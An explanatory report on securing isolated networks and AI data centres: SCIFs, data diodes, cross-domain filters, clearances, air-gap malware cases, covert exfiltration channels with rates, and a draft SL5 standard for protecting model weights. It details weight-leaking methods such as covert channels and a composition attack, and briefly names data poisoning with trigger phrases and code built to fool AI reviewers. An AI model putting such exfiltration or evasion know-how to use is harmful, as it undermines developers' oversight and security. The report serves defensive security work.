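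SCIF specifications do not require radio shielding everywhere, so the Security Industry Association overstates the case when it calls a properly built SCIF "immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques". *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, published by In Compliance Magazine, describes widespread confusion in the industry about which performance requirements apply. Some parts of government have become stricter. A January 2023 directive made radio countermeasures mandatory for all new US Navy SCIFs, according to a 2024 presentation by NAVFAC Far East, a Navy construction command. By contrast, the standards that commercial data centres follow rarely require enough protection against radio eavesdropping, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found.

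Signals can also escape along wires, where shielding doesn't stop them, so engineers divide equipment into red and black. Red equipment handles unencrypted secrets, and black equipment handles data that is encrypted or was never secret. An encryption device between them turns red data into black data. If a red cable runs close to a black one, its current can induce a weak copy of the unencrypted signal in the black cable, which would then carry that copy out of the building along with the encrypted version. To prevent this, engineers keep red and black equipment apart and filter the power lines they share.

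The analyst's colleagues at the other site can now receive the report. If they were in the next building, it could travel unencrypted through a cable route built to prevent or reveal tampering. Over a longer distance, it must pass through an encryption device. In their draft for AI developers, Thiergart and colleagues adopt an NSA principle called the "Rule of Two" and use two devices from different suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. They still list as an open question whether a long-distance link can be made secure against a state. Encryption also doesn't stop theft by someone already on the red side, because the device encrypts stolen data like any other data.

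### How information crosses the boundary

A classified network is useful only if data can enter and leave it. Analysts need news reports, maps and software updates from less secret networks, and their findings have to reach the people who need them, such as a ship's captain who needs to know about a submarine.

Moving data upwards is the easier task. A data diode has one circuit that can only send and another that can only receive, according to Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks*. Typically, the first is a light source and the second a light sensor, joined by an optical fibre. If the sensor is on the Top Secret side, news reports can enter but the submarine report can't leave, whatever software either side runs. The diode in effect enforces Bell and LaPadula's writing rule in hardware, without anyone having to recognise a secret.

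The diode guarantees only that data travels in one direction. Malicious software can still enter inside a map or an update, though it can't send anything back through the diode. Without a return path, the receiving computer also can't confirm that a file has arrived intact. A diode installed the other way round, to send activity logs out for monitoring, would keep hostile commands out of the network but wouldn't stop secrets from leaving.

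The finding for the captain has to travel downwards, so it needs a device that checks content. Such devices are known in the trade as cross-domain solutions, meaning hardware and software that move data between networks at different classification levels. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* describes the steps. The sender's connection ends at the device, which breaks a complicated file, such as a Word document, into simpler and simpler parts until ordinary filters can inspect them. The data then crosses a one-way link and a new connection begins on the other side, so the two networks never share a live connection that an attacker could exploit.

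Breaking a file apart matters because much of its content doesn't appear on screen. The analyst may have deleted a Top Secret paragraph from the captain's version, but the file's revision history could still contain it. A simple filter searches for things known to be bad, such as a particular virus or a "Top Secret" label. Waterfall Security's *Cross-Domain Solutions* (2025) also describes a stricter device that extracts only the parts known to be acceptable, such as plain text, and makes a new file from them. This removes the revision history even if nobody thought to look for it.

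Even the strict method can't reliably check what a message means. If the analyst describes the submarine's weakness in harmless-looking words, a filter may have no rule that catches it. Steganography, the hiding of data inside ordinary-looking messages, poses a similar problem because the visible text can be entirely acceptable. A human reviewer may catch a careless disclosure but is less likely to notice a deliberate code.

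According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks*, the NSA's "Raise the Bar" guidelines require hardware-enforced one-way transfer for any traffic between a secure network and a high-threat one, which may be the internet or just a connected network with a lower classification. But many devices carry data both ways. Boeing's *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection* advertises one that links unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks, with hundreds of installations over more than 20 years. Two one-way links in opposite directions make a two-way connection, so security then depends entirely on the filters. The device also becomes a valuable target, and Mercury Systems' *Protect the Gatekeeper* warns that an attacker who gets close to the hardware could tamper with it. All these companies sell security equipment, so their papers are reliable on how it works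 but a poor guide to how often it fails.

The remaining method is to carry data by hand on a disk or memory stick. Some SCIF areas for especially restricted material require advance permission to copy files to approved removable media. Under two-person control, one employee copies the file while a second, who knows what it should contain, watches and confirms the transfer. This guards against a lone thief and catches some mistakes. NCC Group, which sells a data diode, points out that carrying data by hand adds a risk of human error.

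A simple calculation shows the appeal of using two people. If one employee in a thousand is disloyal, and loyalty in one employee is independent of loyalty in another, the chance that both members of a randomly chosen pair are disloyal is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

In practice the risk is higher, because a foreign service can recruit two friends, or one disloyal employee can choose a colleague who signs without looking. Two honest people can also approve a file that contains hidden data, because they see only what the computer displays. Thiergart and colleagues would still apply the two-person rule to the most sensitive areas of an AI developer's isolated network.

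### Clearances, compartments and trust in people

A clearance is the government's decision that a person may have access to secrets up to a certain level. Companies need one too. Mondaq's *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities For Cleared Contractors* explains that officials will not assess a contractor until it finds a sponsor in government or at a company that already has a clearance. In September 2026 the US Department of War announced about 50 mobile SCIFs, or secure rooms, for suppliers that have none of their own. Access to one of these rooms does not give a company the right to see anything secret in it.

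A Top Secret clearance doesn't entitle its holder to read every Top Secret document either. Compartments divide secrets by subject, and a person joins one through a formal briefing. Bell and LaPadula's model includes such categories as sets. If K stands for a set of compartments, a reader must satisfy both conditions:

L(reader) ≥ L(report) and K(reader) ⊇ K(report)

The second condition means that the reader must have access to every compartment the report belongs to. Suppose the submarine report draws on satellite photographs, so that K(report) = {submarines, satellites}. An admiral with a Top Secret clearance and K(admiral) = {submarines} can't read it.

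The building is divided the same way. The 2020 specifications define three types of compartmented area inside a SCIF. In the first, staff may work with restricted material on a screen but not discuss it. In the second, they may also discuss it, so the room must keep sound in. In the third, they may also store it, and everyone with free access to the area must have been briefed into every compartment there. A visitor may enter only after staff have locked away any material the visitor isn't briefed on and stopped discussing it.

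Compartments limit how much one spy can take, and they shorten the list of suspects after a leak. They offer no protection against someone authorized to be in the compartment, such as an analyst. The defenses against that person are background checks and the fear of punishment. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, recalls that in the era of punched cards people commonly believed physical protection and background checks were enough to keep data safe. But a background check can only examine a person's past, and someone who was loyal when hired may later run into debt or come to resent their employer.

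US rules no longer rely on the initial check alone. Companies with clearances must also run insider-threat programmes. DCSA, the Defense Department agency that oversees these contractors, traces this requirement to a presidential order in *ISL 2026-01* (2026) and assesses whether companies comply. Monitoring can reveal an analyst who opens far more files than the job requires, but it is less likely to reveal one who steals only the reports that the job involves.

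Software is not vetted this way. A program has no clearance of its own and acts at the level of whoever runs it. Bell and LaPadula described the programs in their model as "surrogates for the users". The Purdue slides say that programs can't be trusted because someone may have hidden a Trojan horse in the code. The designers of these systems therefore expected harmful software to be an implant serving a person who wanted the secrets, and they made no provision for a program that pursued an aim of its own.

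## How air-gapped systems are breached, and how much can get out

A foreign intelligence service that wants the submarine report from an air-gapped network has to get malicious software onto a computer inside, and then get the report out. Attackers have managed the first step many times. The second is usually harder because the software has no internet connection to send the report over. The difficulty depends largely on how much data the attacker wants, so an AI company's model weights are much harder to get out than its passwords, which are far smaller.

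### Getting in

In 2008 a malicious program called Agent.btz infected classified networks of the US military, spreading through USB drives and other removable storage. According to an account from The Register, quoted by LampLighter (2026) in *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives*, the infection began with a drive in a laptop that had access to US Central Command, and pilots used one drive on both classified and unclassified computers. The Defense Department reacted by banning removable flash drives on all government computers, as Guri (2024) notes in *Mind The Gap*, a survey of air-gap security.

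Stuxnet, which security researchers found in 2010, also travelled on USB drives. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The security firm Symantec found that it exploited a flaw that let it run from an infected drive without anyone launching it, according to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*. Most of the infections were in Iran. The worm attacked a single type of industrial control system, a computer that operates equipment in places such as factories. Sabotage like this needs only the first of the two steps, getting in. The worm's makers can build the instructions into it beforehand, so limits on outgoing data will not stop it.

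Most attackers want information, however. The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) then known to target air-gapped networks. All 17 were used for espionage, ran on Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on files that Windows opens automatically when someone plugs in a drive. These similarities held even between frameworks that different groups had built 15 years apart. One of the 17, USBferry, targeted isolated networks of the Taiwanese and Philippine militaries, according to Trend Micro's *Tropic Trooper’s USBferry Targets Air-Gapped Networks*.

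Most of the frameworks did not need an accomplice on site. The attackers first infected an ordinary internet-connected computer, for instance with an email attachment. When someone plugged in a USB drive, the malware hid a copy of itself on it. Once an employee carried the drive to the isolated network, the malware ran again, either through a software flaw or because the employee opened what looked like a normal document. The drive then carried stolen files back out. In rarer cases, no internet-connected computer was involved, and ESET concluded that an accomplice must have prepared the drive, run the program and collected the results.

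About half of the malware frameworks could only send data out, so attackers had to decide in advance what the malware should look for. USBCulprit, which researchers discovered in 2020, searched for documents and presentations and hid encrypted copies of them on a USB drive. The other half could also receive commands, though most understood only a few simple ones.

ESET's list contains only attacks that someone discovered, and several had gone on for years before anyone noticed. Security companies learn about new malware largely from reports that their products send over the internet, and a computer on an air-gapped network sends none. Three of the frameworks are known only from leaked CIA documents, and ESET has never found a copy of them in use. The absence of Linux attacks from the list is therefore only weak evidence that they don't happen, which matters to AI developers because they train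 and run their models mostly on Linux machines.

Later cases follow the same pattern. ESET found that a group called GoldenJackal had attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, and used a second set of tools against a government organisation in an EU country from May 2022 to March 2024. In the embassy attack, the drive had to cross the gap three times. On the first trip, it infected the isolated computer, probably because an employee clicked on a program disguised as a folder, and collected information about that computer. When the drive returned to the connected computer, the malware sent this information to the attackers and received more programs. On the third trip, those programs ran on the isolated computer without anyone clicking on them. ESET never traced how the group first got into the connected computer, and had to infer that a component existed to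 copy files from the isolated computer to the drive.

The most recent campaign dates from December 2025. In *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, Park (2026), of the security company Zscaler, attributes it to a group backed by North Korea. One of the group's programs uses a hidden folder on removable drives to carry commands in and stolen data out. Another hides the files on a drive and puts malicious shortcuts with the same names in their place, so that employees infect the next computer when they open what look like their own files. Park does not name an air-gapped organisation that the group breached, so the campaign is evidence of the group's capabilities and its interest in isolated networks, but not of a successful theft from one.

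### Getting out without a drive

If a site bans removable drives, or has guards search everyone who leaves, malware inside would need a covert channel to get data out. Malware can deliberately produce the kind of signals that equipment gives off by accident, which are TEMPEST's main concern. It does this by switching some part of the computer between two states that a receiver can tell apart, one standing for 1 and the other for 0.

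Researchers have sent data out of air-gapped computers using radio waves, sound, light, heat, magnetic fields and power lines. Most of the figures below come from two 2017 papers by Guri and colleagues about signalling with the small indicator lights on computer equipment: *xLED*, which collects published rates, and *LED-it-GO*, which collects distances. Every channel in the table requires malware already running on the isolated computer.

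| Carrier | Source of the signal | Published rate | Range | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Video cable | 480 bits per second | About 5–10 m | A phone that can receive FM radio |
| Radio | Connection between processor and memory | 1–1,000 bits per second | About 5–10 m | A compromised mobile phone |
| Radio | USB connector | 4,800 bits per second | About 5–10 m | A simple radio receiver |
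| Sound | Speakers | Under 100 bits per second | About 15 m | Speakers on the computer and a microphone nearby |
| Sound | Hard disk | 3 bits per second | 2 m | A disk with moving parts and a microphone nearby |
| Sound | Cooling fans | 0.25 bits per second | 8 m | A phone or other microphone nearby |
| Light | Hard-drive light | 15–4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | A camera or light sensor that can see the light |
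| Light | Keyboard lights | 150 bits per second | Line of sight | The same |
| Heat | Processor | 1–8 bits per hour | 40 cm | A second infected computer beside the first |
| Magnetic field | Processor | No figure in Guri's survey | Nearby | A phone or magnetic sensor |
| Power line | Current drawn by the computer | No figure in Guri's survey | Along the wiring | Access to the power line |

The rates come from laboratory demonstrations, and conditions in a real office would be harder for the attacker. A phone loses the signal when its owner walks away, noise from other machines drowns out faint sounds, and a change in room temperature disturbs the heat channel. Radio channels depend on exact timing, which can be disrupted when several virtual machines share one physical computer, as they often do in data centres.

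Ranges can be longer than the table suggests. In 2013 Hanspach and a colleague sent data by ultrasound between computers 19.7 metres apart at 20 bits per second, and showed that a chain of infected computers could relay a message to one with an internet connection. Guri writes that a camera, for example on a drone, can pick up signals from indicator lights from tens or hundreds of metres away. A data hall without windows would block the view of a camera outside, but an attacker could also take control of one of the building's own cameras.

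Defenders can close some channels easily. Removing a computer's speakers closes that channel, but the fans remain a possible channel because the computer needs them for cooling. A metal shell, or Faraday cage, blocks most radio signals but is less effective against low-frequency magnetic fields. Guri and colleagues designed the magnetic channel in *MAGNETO* (2018) for shielded computers, though it needs a receiver very close to the machine. *COVID-bit* (2022) also lists magnetic fields among the ways to get data out of a computer in a Faraday cage.

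Researchers keep finding new channels, because almost any component that draws power, moves or glows can be made to send a signal. *RAMBO* (2024) describes radio signals from a computer's memory chips, and *SmartAttack* (2025) uses a smartwatch as the receiver, so a site that bans phones but allows watches would still be exposed. The newest method, in *SPECTER* (2026), switches a USB device's power on and off instead of hiding data in what the computer sends to the device. It works only if both the computer and the device support the necessary controls, and the switching can cause on-screen notifications, visible changes in charging or interruptions to the device. With some combinations of equipment, the researchers received nothing.

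Most of these channels only carry data out, so an attacker cannot use them to send the malware new commands. *BitWhisper* (2015) introduced the heat channel, which lets two neighbouring computers exchange messages, though very slowly, because each can both warm up and measure its own temperature. In the same year, Shamir and colleagues used a laser more than a kilometre away to send signals into a building, where an office scanner received them. A channel into the network would matter to an attacker who wanted to control something inside it as well as steal from it.

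### What fits through

A rate of 1,000 bits per second is a convenient figure for estimates. Several of the channels in the table cannot reach it, and the fastest are only four to five times quicker. At that rate, a 4,096-bit encryption key takes

4,096 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second ≈ 4 seconds

Ten megabytes of source code takes

10^7 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

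and the example model takes

1.6 × 10^13 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 1.6 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 500 years

Other rates change these times a great deal, but the weights remain out of reach of a single channel:

| Rate | 4,096-bit key | One page of text | 10 megabytes of code | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 bits per second (USB connector) | 0.9 seconds | 3 seconds | 4.6 hours | 106 years |
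| 1,000 bits per second | 4 seconds | 16 seconds | 22 hours | 500 years |
| 0.25 bits per second (fans) | 4.6 hours | 18 hours | 10 years | 2 million years |
| 8 bits per hour (heat) | 3 weeks | 12 weeks | 1,100 years | 230 million years |

Covert channels therefore mainly threaten small secrets, such as keys, passwords and a page describing a training method. Even the fans could leak any of these within a day. The faster channels could also leak code, particularly if the attacker takes only the important files. The 2-megabyte training pipeline estimated earlier would take about four and a half hours to leak at 1,000 bits per second.

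Weights are safer, but the 500-year figure assumes a single transmitter. A large data centre has thousands of machines. If 500 of them each sent a different part of the file at 1,000 bits per second, the whole model would be out in about a year. The attacker would have to infect all 500, place receivers close enough to tell their signals apart, and avoid detection for a year. This is far harder than leaking one key, but the transmission rate alone does not rule it out.

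An attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen backup disk, needs to send out only the key. Changing the key afterwards protects only new copies. Developers therefore have good reason to keep keys inside dedicated hardware, where malware on the main computer cannot read them.

Removable drives are much faster than any channel in the tables. If someone carries a full 64-gigabyte drive out of the building once a day, the average rate is

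64 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.9 million bits per second

which is nearly 6,000 times the rate in the estimates above. The example model would be out in 32 days. The caps on outgoing traffic that some security designs prescribe would have no effect on this, because the drive never passes through the connection that they limit.

### Would anyone bother?

Sceptics point out that there is little evidence of covert channels being used outside the laboratory. ESET found no case, confirmed or suspected, in which any of the 17 frameworks used one. It advised defenders to address the methods attackers actually use, above all USB drives, before those never seen in a publicly disclosed attack. In 2013 the security researcher Dragos Ruiu did report malware that communicated between computers by ultrasound, but nobody has published a peer-reviewed analysis of such a case.

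The sceptics also point out that most demonstrations start with malware already on the isolated computer and a receiver a few metres away. An attacker who can get an infected drive into the building can often get data out on the same drive, in larger amounts and with much less trouble than by the demonstrated methods. An accomplice willing to stand beside the computer with a phone might photograph the screen instead.

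But a state can arrange both the infection and the receiver. The USB attacks show that it can get malware inside, and the receiver could be an unwitting employee's infected phone or an internet-connected computer on the next desk. At least one state has built equipment for this. NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe Cottonmouth, a USB device with a hidden radio that can communicate with software on an air-gapped computer. Cottonmouth shows that an intelligence agency thought it worth sending radio signals across an air gap, though not that spies use fans or indicator lights, since it has a purpose-built transmitter. Attackers can also use a machine's emissions without malware. In the 1940s, Bell Labs engineers listened to a working US army cipher centre from about 25 metres away and recovered roughly three quarters of its messages within a few hours, according to Hindustan Times.

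Covert channels are most relevant to the best-defended sites, where attackers have few other ways to get data out, and to secrets small enough to fit through them. If a site takes in software updates through a data diode and lets no drives leave, a covert channel could be the only way for malware to send anything back. An attacker would have little use for one at an ordinary office where people carry drives back and forth, so a company that still allows USB drives should deal with those first.

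The signals are hard to detect. Guri notes that monitoring for unusual emissions produces many false alarms, because ordinary computers and screens also emit signals, and that malware with high privileges can evade detection software on the same machine. Distance, shielding, and a ban on phones, watches and other possible receivers near the equipment are more dependable, and they work even if the defender never finds the malware.

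### Ordinary failures

Sometimes a network is less isolated than its owners believe, and many breaches need neither a sophisticated worm nor a radio signal. In June 2026, the security company Sygnia described a Chinese-linked group, Velvet Ant, that had spent close to a decade inside a network with no direct internet access (The Hacker News, 2026). The earliest traces dated from 2016.

The group got in through trust relationships between servers. According to Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu*, it first took over a public web server, which could reach an internal server, which could reach a machine in the isolated part of the network. The group could then run commands inside by sending a web request to the public server. The isolated part had no air gap, though Centrum.cz calls it air-gapped, because outsiders could reach it through the chain of servers.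 Each connection in such a chain may have a sensible purpose, and people who approve them one at a time may never notice that together they form a path from the internet.

Isolation then made the repair harder. The attackers had altered the Linux programs that check who may log in, and an error in replacing those programs could have locked the administrators out. The administrators also could not download clean copies, because the machines had no internet access. Sygnia built a replica of the network and tested each recovery step there first.

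Updates cause a similar problem. In the decade before ESET's review, Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files, but a fix reaches an isolated computer only when someone brings it in. If staff put this off, attackers can use flaws that Microsoft has already fixed. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at ESET, warned that an air gap does not stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits". Installing every update promptly also carries a risk, because a supplier that has been hacked may deliver malware with a valid signature.

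Maintenance laptops are easy to overlook. An engineer who comes to repair the cooling system or replace a network switch may plug in a laptop that was on the internet the day before. The laptop can carry malware in and data out like a USB drive, but a ban on removable storage may not cover it. A site can avoid this risk by keeping its own service laptops and never letting them leave, if outside engineers agree to use them.

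Finally, staff can take secrets with them. Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, the head of the Indian Air Force, told a security conference in Delhi that adversaries are turning to insiders because India's defence networks are air-gapped. The United States has had several such cases. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents in 2010, two years after Agent.btz led to the ban on flash drives. Snowden, an NSA contractor, reportedly copied classified files to portable storage devices before he passed them to journalists in 2013. In 2016 the authorities arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, for stealing classified documents and data over a long period.

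## Isolated data centres designed for AI

Classified networks mostly carry documents and messages, but an AI company that wanted the same isolation would have to extend it to thousands of accelerators and to researchers who change their software every day. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of a standard for such isolation at SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project aims to enable US AI companies to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

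Nobody can build a shielded data centre or redesign a chip in six months, so version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. It leaves most ordinary precautions to existing government standards, so a company that met every requirement in the draft would still fall short of SL5.

The draft assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is mainly meant to protect "covered models", which a company has decided are capable enough to need SL5. It also covers research and software, the data that goes into models and the answers that come out. Besides keeping these secret, the draft aims to prevent attackers from corrupting a model or shutting down the data centre.

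Thiergart and colleagues have in mind an AI company that is close to automating its own research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. An air gap is therefore practical for the company, even though ordinary customers cannot reach a model on a network with no outside connections. A company that depends on selling its best model to the public could not keep every copy of it on such a network.

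### From a researcher's desk to the weights

A researcher studying what happens inside a covered model when it writes faulty code may work in an office in San Francisco, far from the data centre that holds the model. The office must still meet the same standard as the data centre, so it is a Red Zone, an area built to rules adapted from those for SCIFs. The researcher enters through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, which prevent anyone from following the researcher in. Phones stay outside, because the draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones.

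The computer on the desk is in the outer part of the isolated network, where the researcher can write code, test it and use less sensitive models. AI models can also run experiments here, on machines that restrict what the experiments can do. The covered model's weights are in a weight enclave, an inner network for the machines that need direct access to them. Training, fine-tuning, answering questions and studying the model's internal calculations happen there.

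The researcher has to finish the program outside the enclave, have it tested and signed, and then send it in. They can't log in and type commands, and the enclave runs only programs on an approved list. A digital signature is a number computed from the program with a secret key, and it stops matching if anyone changes a single character. Every correction therefore needs another round of tests and another signature, which is a large change for someone used to editing a line and running the code again.

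Inside the enclave, an ordinary computer, the host, passes the program to an accelerator, which checks the signature itself. Only the accelerator decrypts the weights, in a part of its memory that the host cannot access, and it encrypts everything it sends out, including to other accelerators. If the hardware worked as intended, someone who had taken over the host would see only encrypted data.

The racks stand in shielded cabinets that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, letting through one ten-billionth of the power. That would defeat most of the radio channels that researchers have demonstrated on air-gapped computers. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether every enclave needs the full 100 decibels.

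The results leave over a connection with a hardware limit on its speed, and this affects the researcher more than a colleague who only wants the model's answers. Suppose the example model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 internal numbers of 2 bytes for every token:

100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2 million bytes per token

A full record of the model's internal state is roughly 500,000 times as large as the text it produces, which takes up about 4 bytes per token. The researcher will therefore have to analyse that record inside the enclave and take out a summary. Thiergart and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce the data sent out, such as removing a model's reasoning from its answers. A covered model could also send out only the outline of an experiment, which a less capable model on the outer network would carry out.

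### What "air-gapped" means across several sites

The San Francisco office can reach the distant data centre because the draft allows encrypted links between sites. The network is air-gapped in that it doesn't connect to any other network, but its cables may run for hundreds of kilometres through places the company doesn't control. A state could tap the cables and record the traffic, or attack the encryption devices at either end.

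Each link needs two encryption devices in series, and both must meet a US government standard for commercial equipment. The NSA certifies stronger devices, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them. Any enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if encrypted. SCIF rules require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic. One of the draft's three main open questions is whether these measures are enough against a state attacker over long distances.

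A weight enclave must fit inside one facility and may not be networked directly to another enclave. The draft does not yet specify whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own rack. The term "air-gapped", which strictly means having no connection to another network, is used even more loosely for enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues call them air-gapped subnetworks, but each has a narrow, guarded connection through which code and questions enter from the outer network and answers return.

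Anything too large for that connection must travel on an encrypted disk, which is a serious obstacle to training one model at several sites. During training, each group of accelerators works out gradients, the corrections that its share of the data suggests for the weights, and the groups then combine them. For the example model, one full set of gradients at 2 bytes each is as large as the model, 2 terabytes. Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative idea, sites that carry out reinforcement learning separately and exchange gradients by disk once a day. A courier who delivered one set a day would achieve an average rate of

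1.6 × 10^13 bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 185 million bits per second

That is a respectable rate, but the delay is a problem. Ordinary training combines gradients after every step, often within seconds, so a daily exchange would need a different training method.

The industry is moving towards connecting data centres rather than isolating them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes how Microsoft links data centres in different places with dedicated optical fibre so that they can train a model together almost in real time. A company that had built its training around such links would have to redesign that training to move it into weight enclaves.

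Using disks also reintroduces the most common way to cross an air gap. Encryption protects the weights if a courier loses a disk, but not from someone at the receiving end who has the key. An infected disk would do less harm than in an ordinary office because the enclave would block unsigned programs. Malware could still exploit a flaw in the approved software that reads the disk.

### Confidential computing

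The researcher's job depends on an accelerator that can keep data hidden from the computer it is plugged into. Confidential computing does this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip. The hardware blocks all other software from reading it, including the operating system and the data centre operator's tools.

The owner of the weights also needs to check that the chip receiving them is genuine and running the right software, a process called attestation. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of its software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The owner compares the fingerprint with the expected one and sends the secret data only if they match. In a design published by NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI accelerators, a developer delivers its encrypted model to a customer's own machines, and attestation verifies the hardware and software there.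 The customer can use the model, but the developer keeps control of the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes between using the technology to protect the customer's data and using it to protect the model when the model answers questions. RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends the technology for SL4 and SL5 where it is available, as Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) points out. Irregular's chief executive co-authored that report, so the two recommendations are not independent.

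The SL5 draft requires accelerators that isolate memory and verify code themselves, which existing products don't yet do. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that, with current graphics processors, the main processor's trusted environment encrypts the weights before they cross to the graphics processor, which decrypts them into a protected region of its memory. According to Thiergart and colleagues, even NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor's trusted environment to isolate memory and verify code. The draft rules out this dependence because an attacker who broke into that environment could undo the accelerator's protection as well.

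Makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. That may be reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company, but not for an AI data centre defending against an intelligence service that can bribe a technician.

Someone with physical access to an accelerator may be able to read model weights by probing the hardware, even when confidential computing is in use, as *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains. Confidential computing controls who may read the accelerator's main memory but does not encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights at every step would slow the chip too much. The protection also fails if any machine that handles the weights doesn't support the technology. According to the paper, confidential computing adds a delay of 10–20%, and most models in commercial use run without it. Without it, weights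 travel unencrypted from the host to the accelerator, and earlier researchers had reconstructed a neural network exactly from recordings of that traffic alone.

Jain and colleagues propose software that shuffles the weights and scatters them across memory, so that a thief who copies the memory's raw contents gets scrambled data. They aim to make theft harder, not impossible, and they assume that the host's operating system is trustworthy. The SL5 draft assumes that an attacker may control the host, so shuffling could add protection but could not replace the missing hardware.

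Signed programs can also leak weights if someone runs them in the wrong order. A layer of a model multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights. If the list is all zeros except for a single 1, the result is one column of the table. Normally this does no harm, because many more layers transform the result before another program sends out an answer. But a hijacked host could run the multiplication and then immediately run the program that sends out answers. If a column holds 10,000 weights, each such request would leak all 10,000.

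Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, and they say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. An accelerator could refuse to run any sequence of programs that nobody has approved, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Developers could also merge the steps into one larger program, so that the host can't extract an intermediate result. They wouldn't have to wait for chip makers to do this, but they would have to write more complicated software and verify that each merged program leaks nothing.

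Closing most of the other gaps requires new chips. Buyers have to request security features while the manufacturer is still designing the chip, years before it goes on sale. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but they list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist by then.

### Who may enter

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access it gives to covered models and critical equipment. All employees fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. The obligations grow with the level:

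| Level | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement, criminal record checks and audits of their accounts |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees, notice of travel, and joint approval of critical operations |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights, intensive monitoring and restrictions after leaving the company |

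The company repeats its checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Two people, including at least one SenL-5 custodian, must approve any operation on the weights.

The rule for entering Red Zones is hard to reconcile with these levels. Only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. But every computer on the isolated network is in a Red Zone, including those in research offices. Taken literally, the draft requires a company either to raise most of its researchers to SenL-5, a level meant for custodians of the weights, or to have custodians sit in every research office whenever anyone is working there. Raising the researchers to SenL-5 would greatly enlarge the group an intelligence service could try to recruit from.

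Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. An outside technician replacing a part would also need a SenL-5 employee as an escort throughout the visit, and someone would have to log everything the technician did.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough, and list this among their main open questions. A company may use only sources legally open to it, while a government can also consult its own intelligence files. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict monitoring, and the draft does not settle how to check people who are not US citizens. A company might get help through classified contracts, an information-sharing arrangement, or a new law. Without such help, the two-person requirement has to compensate for weak background checks.

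A similar doubt applies to the buildings. A government official accredits a SCIF, but under the draft a company's own security chief or site manager would certify its Red Zones, and would be under pressure to approve a building the company had already paid for. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how reliable such a certificate would be.

### Chips and data from outside

An isolated data centre still depends on equipment that other companies make. An attacker who altered an accelerator during manufacture could add a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Under the draft, companies should keep a list of their suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors and inspect important parts, for instance with X-rays. They must also test a sample of accelerators to check whether the chips shut out the host and reject unsigned code.

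A sample is good at catching widespread tampering and poor at catching a few altered chips. Suppose a company tests 100 accelerators and each test reliably reveals tampering. If one accelerator in 100 is bad, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If only one in 1,000 is bad, the chance falls to about 10%. A hidden function that stays inactive until it receives a signal could also pass the test.

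Buying from several suppliers would limit the damage any one of them could do, and the draft recommends this where the market allows it. This is mostly not possible for accelerators, because NVIDIA has about 92% of the market, according to a figure Jain and colleagues cite. Accelerators in an enclave accept only firmware (the software built into the chip) signed by the manufacturer. This stops a hijacked host from replacing the firmware, but a thief who stole the manufacturer's signing key could get past the check on every chip that relies on that key. IAPS wants the US government to help by mapping the supply chains of AI data centres and discouraging the purchase of components from China.

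Data also needs checking, because models learn from text and code that anyone may have written. An attacker can plant examples that teach a model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, which is called data poisoning. An attacker could also use prompt injection, or write code designed to fool an AI system that reviews code. An air gap does not stop these attacks, because the company brings the data in itself.

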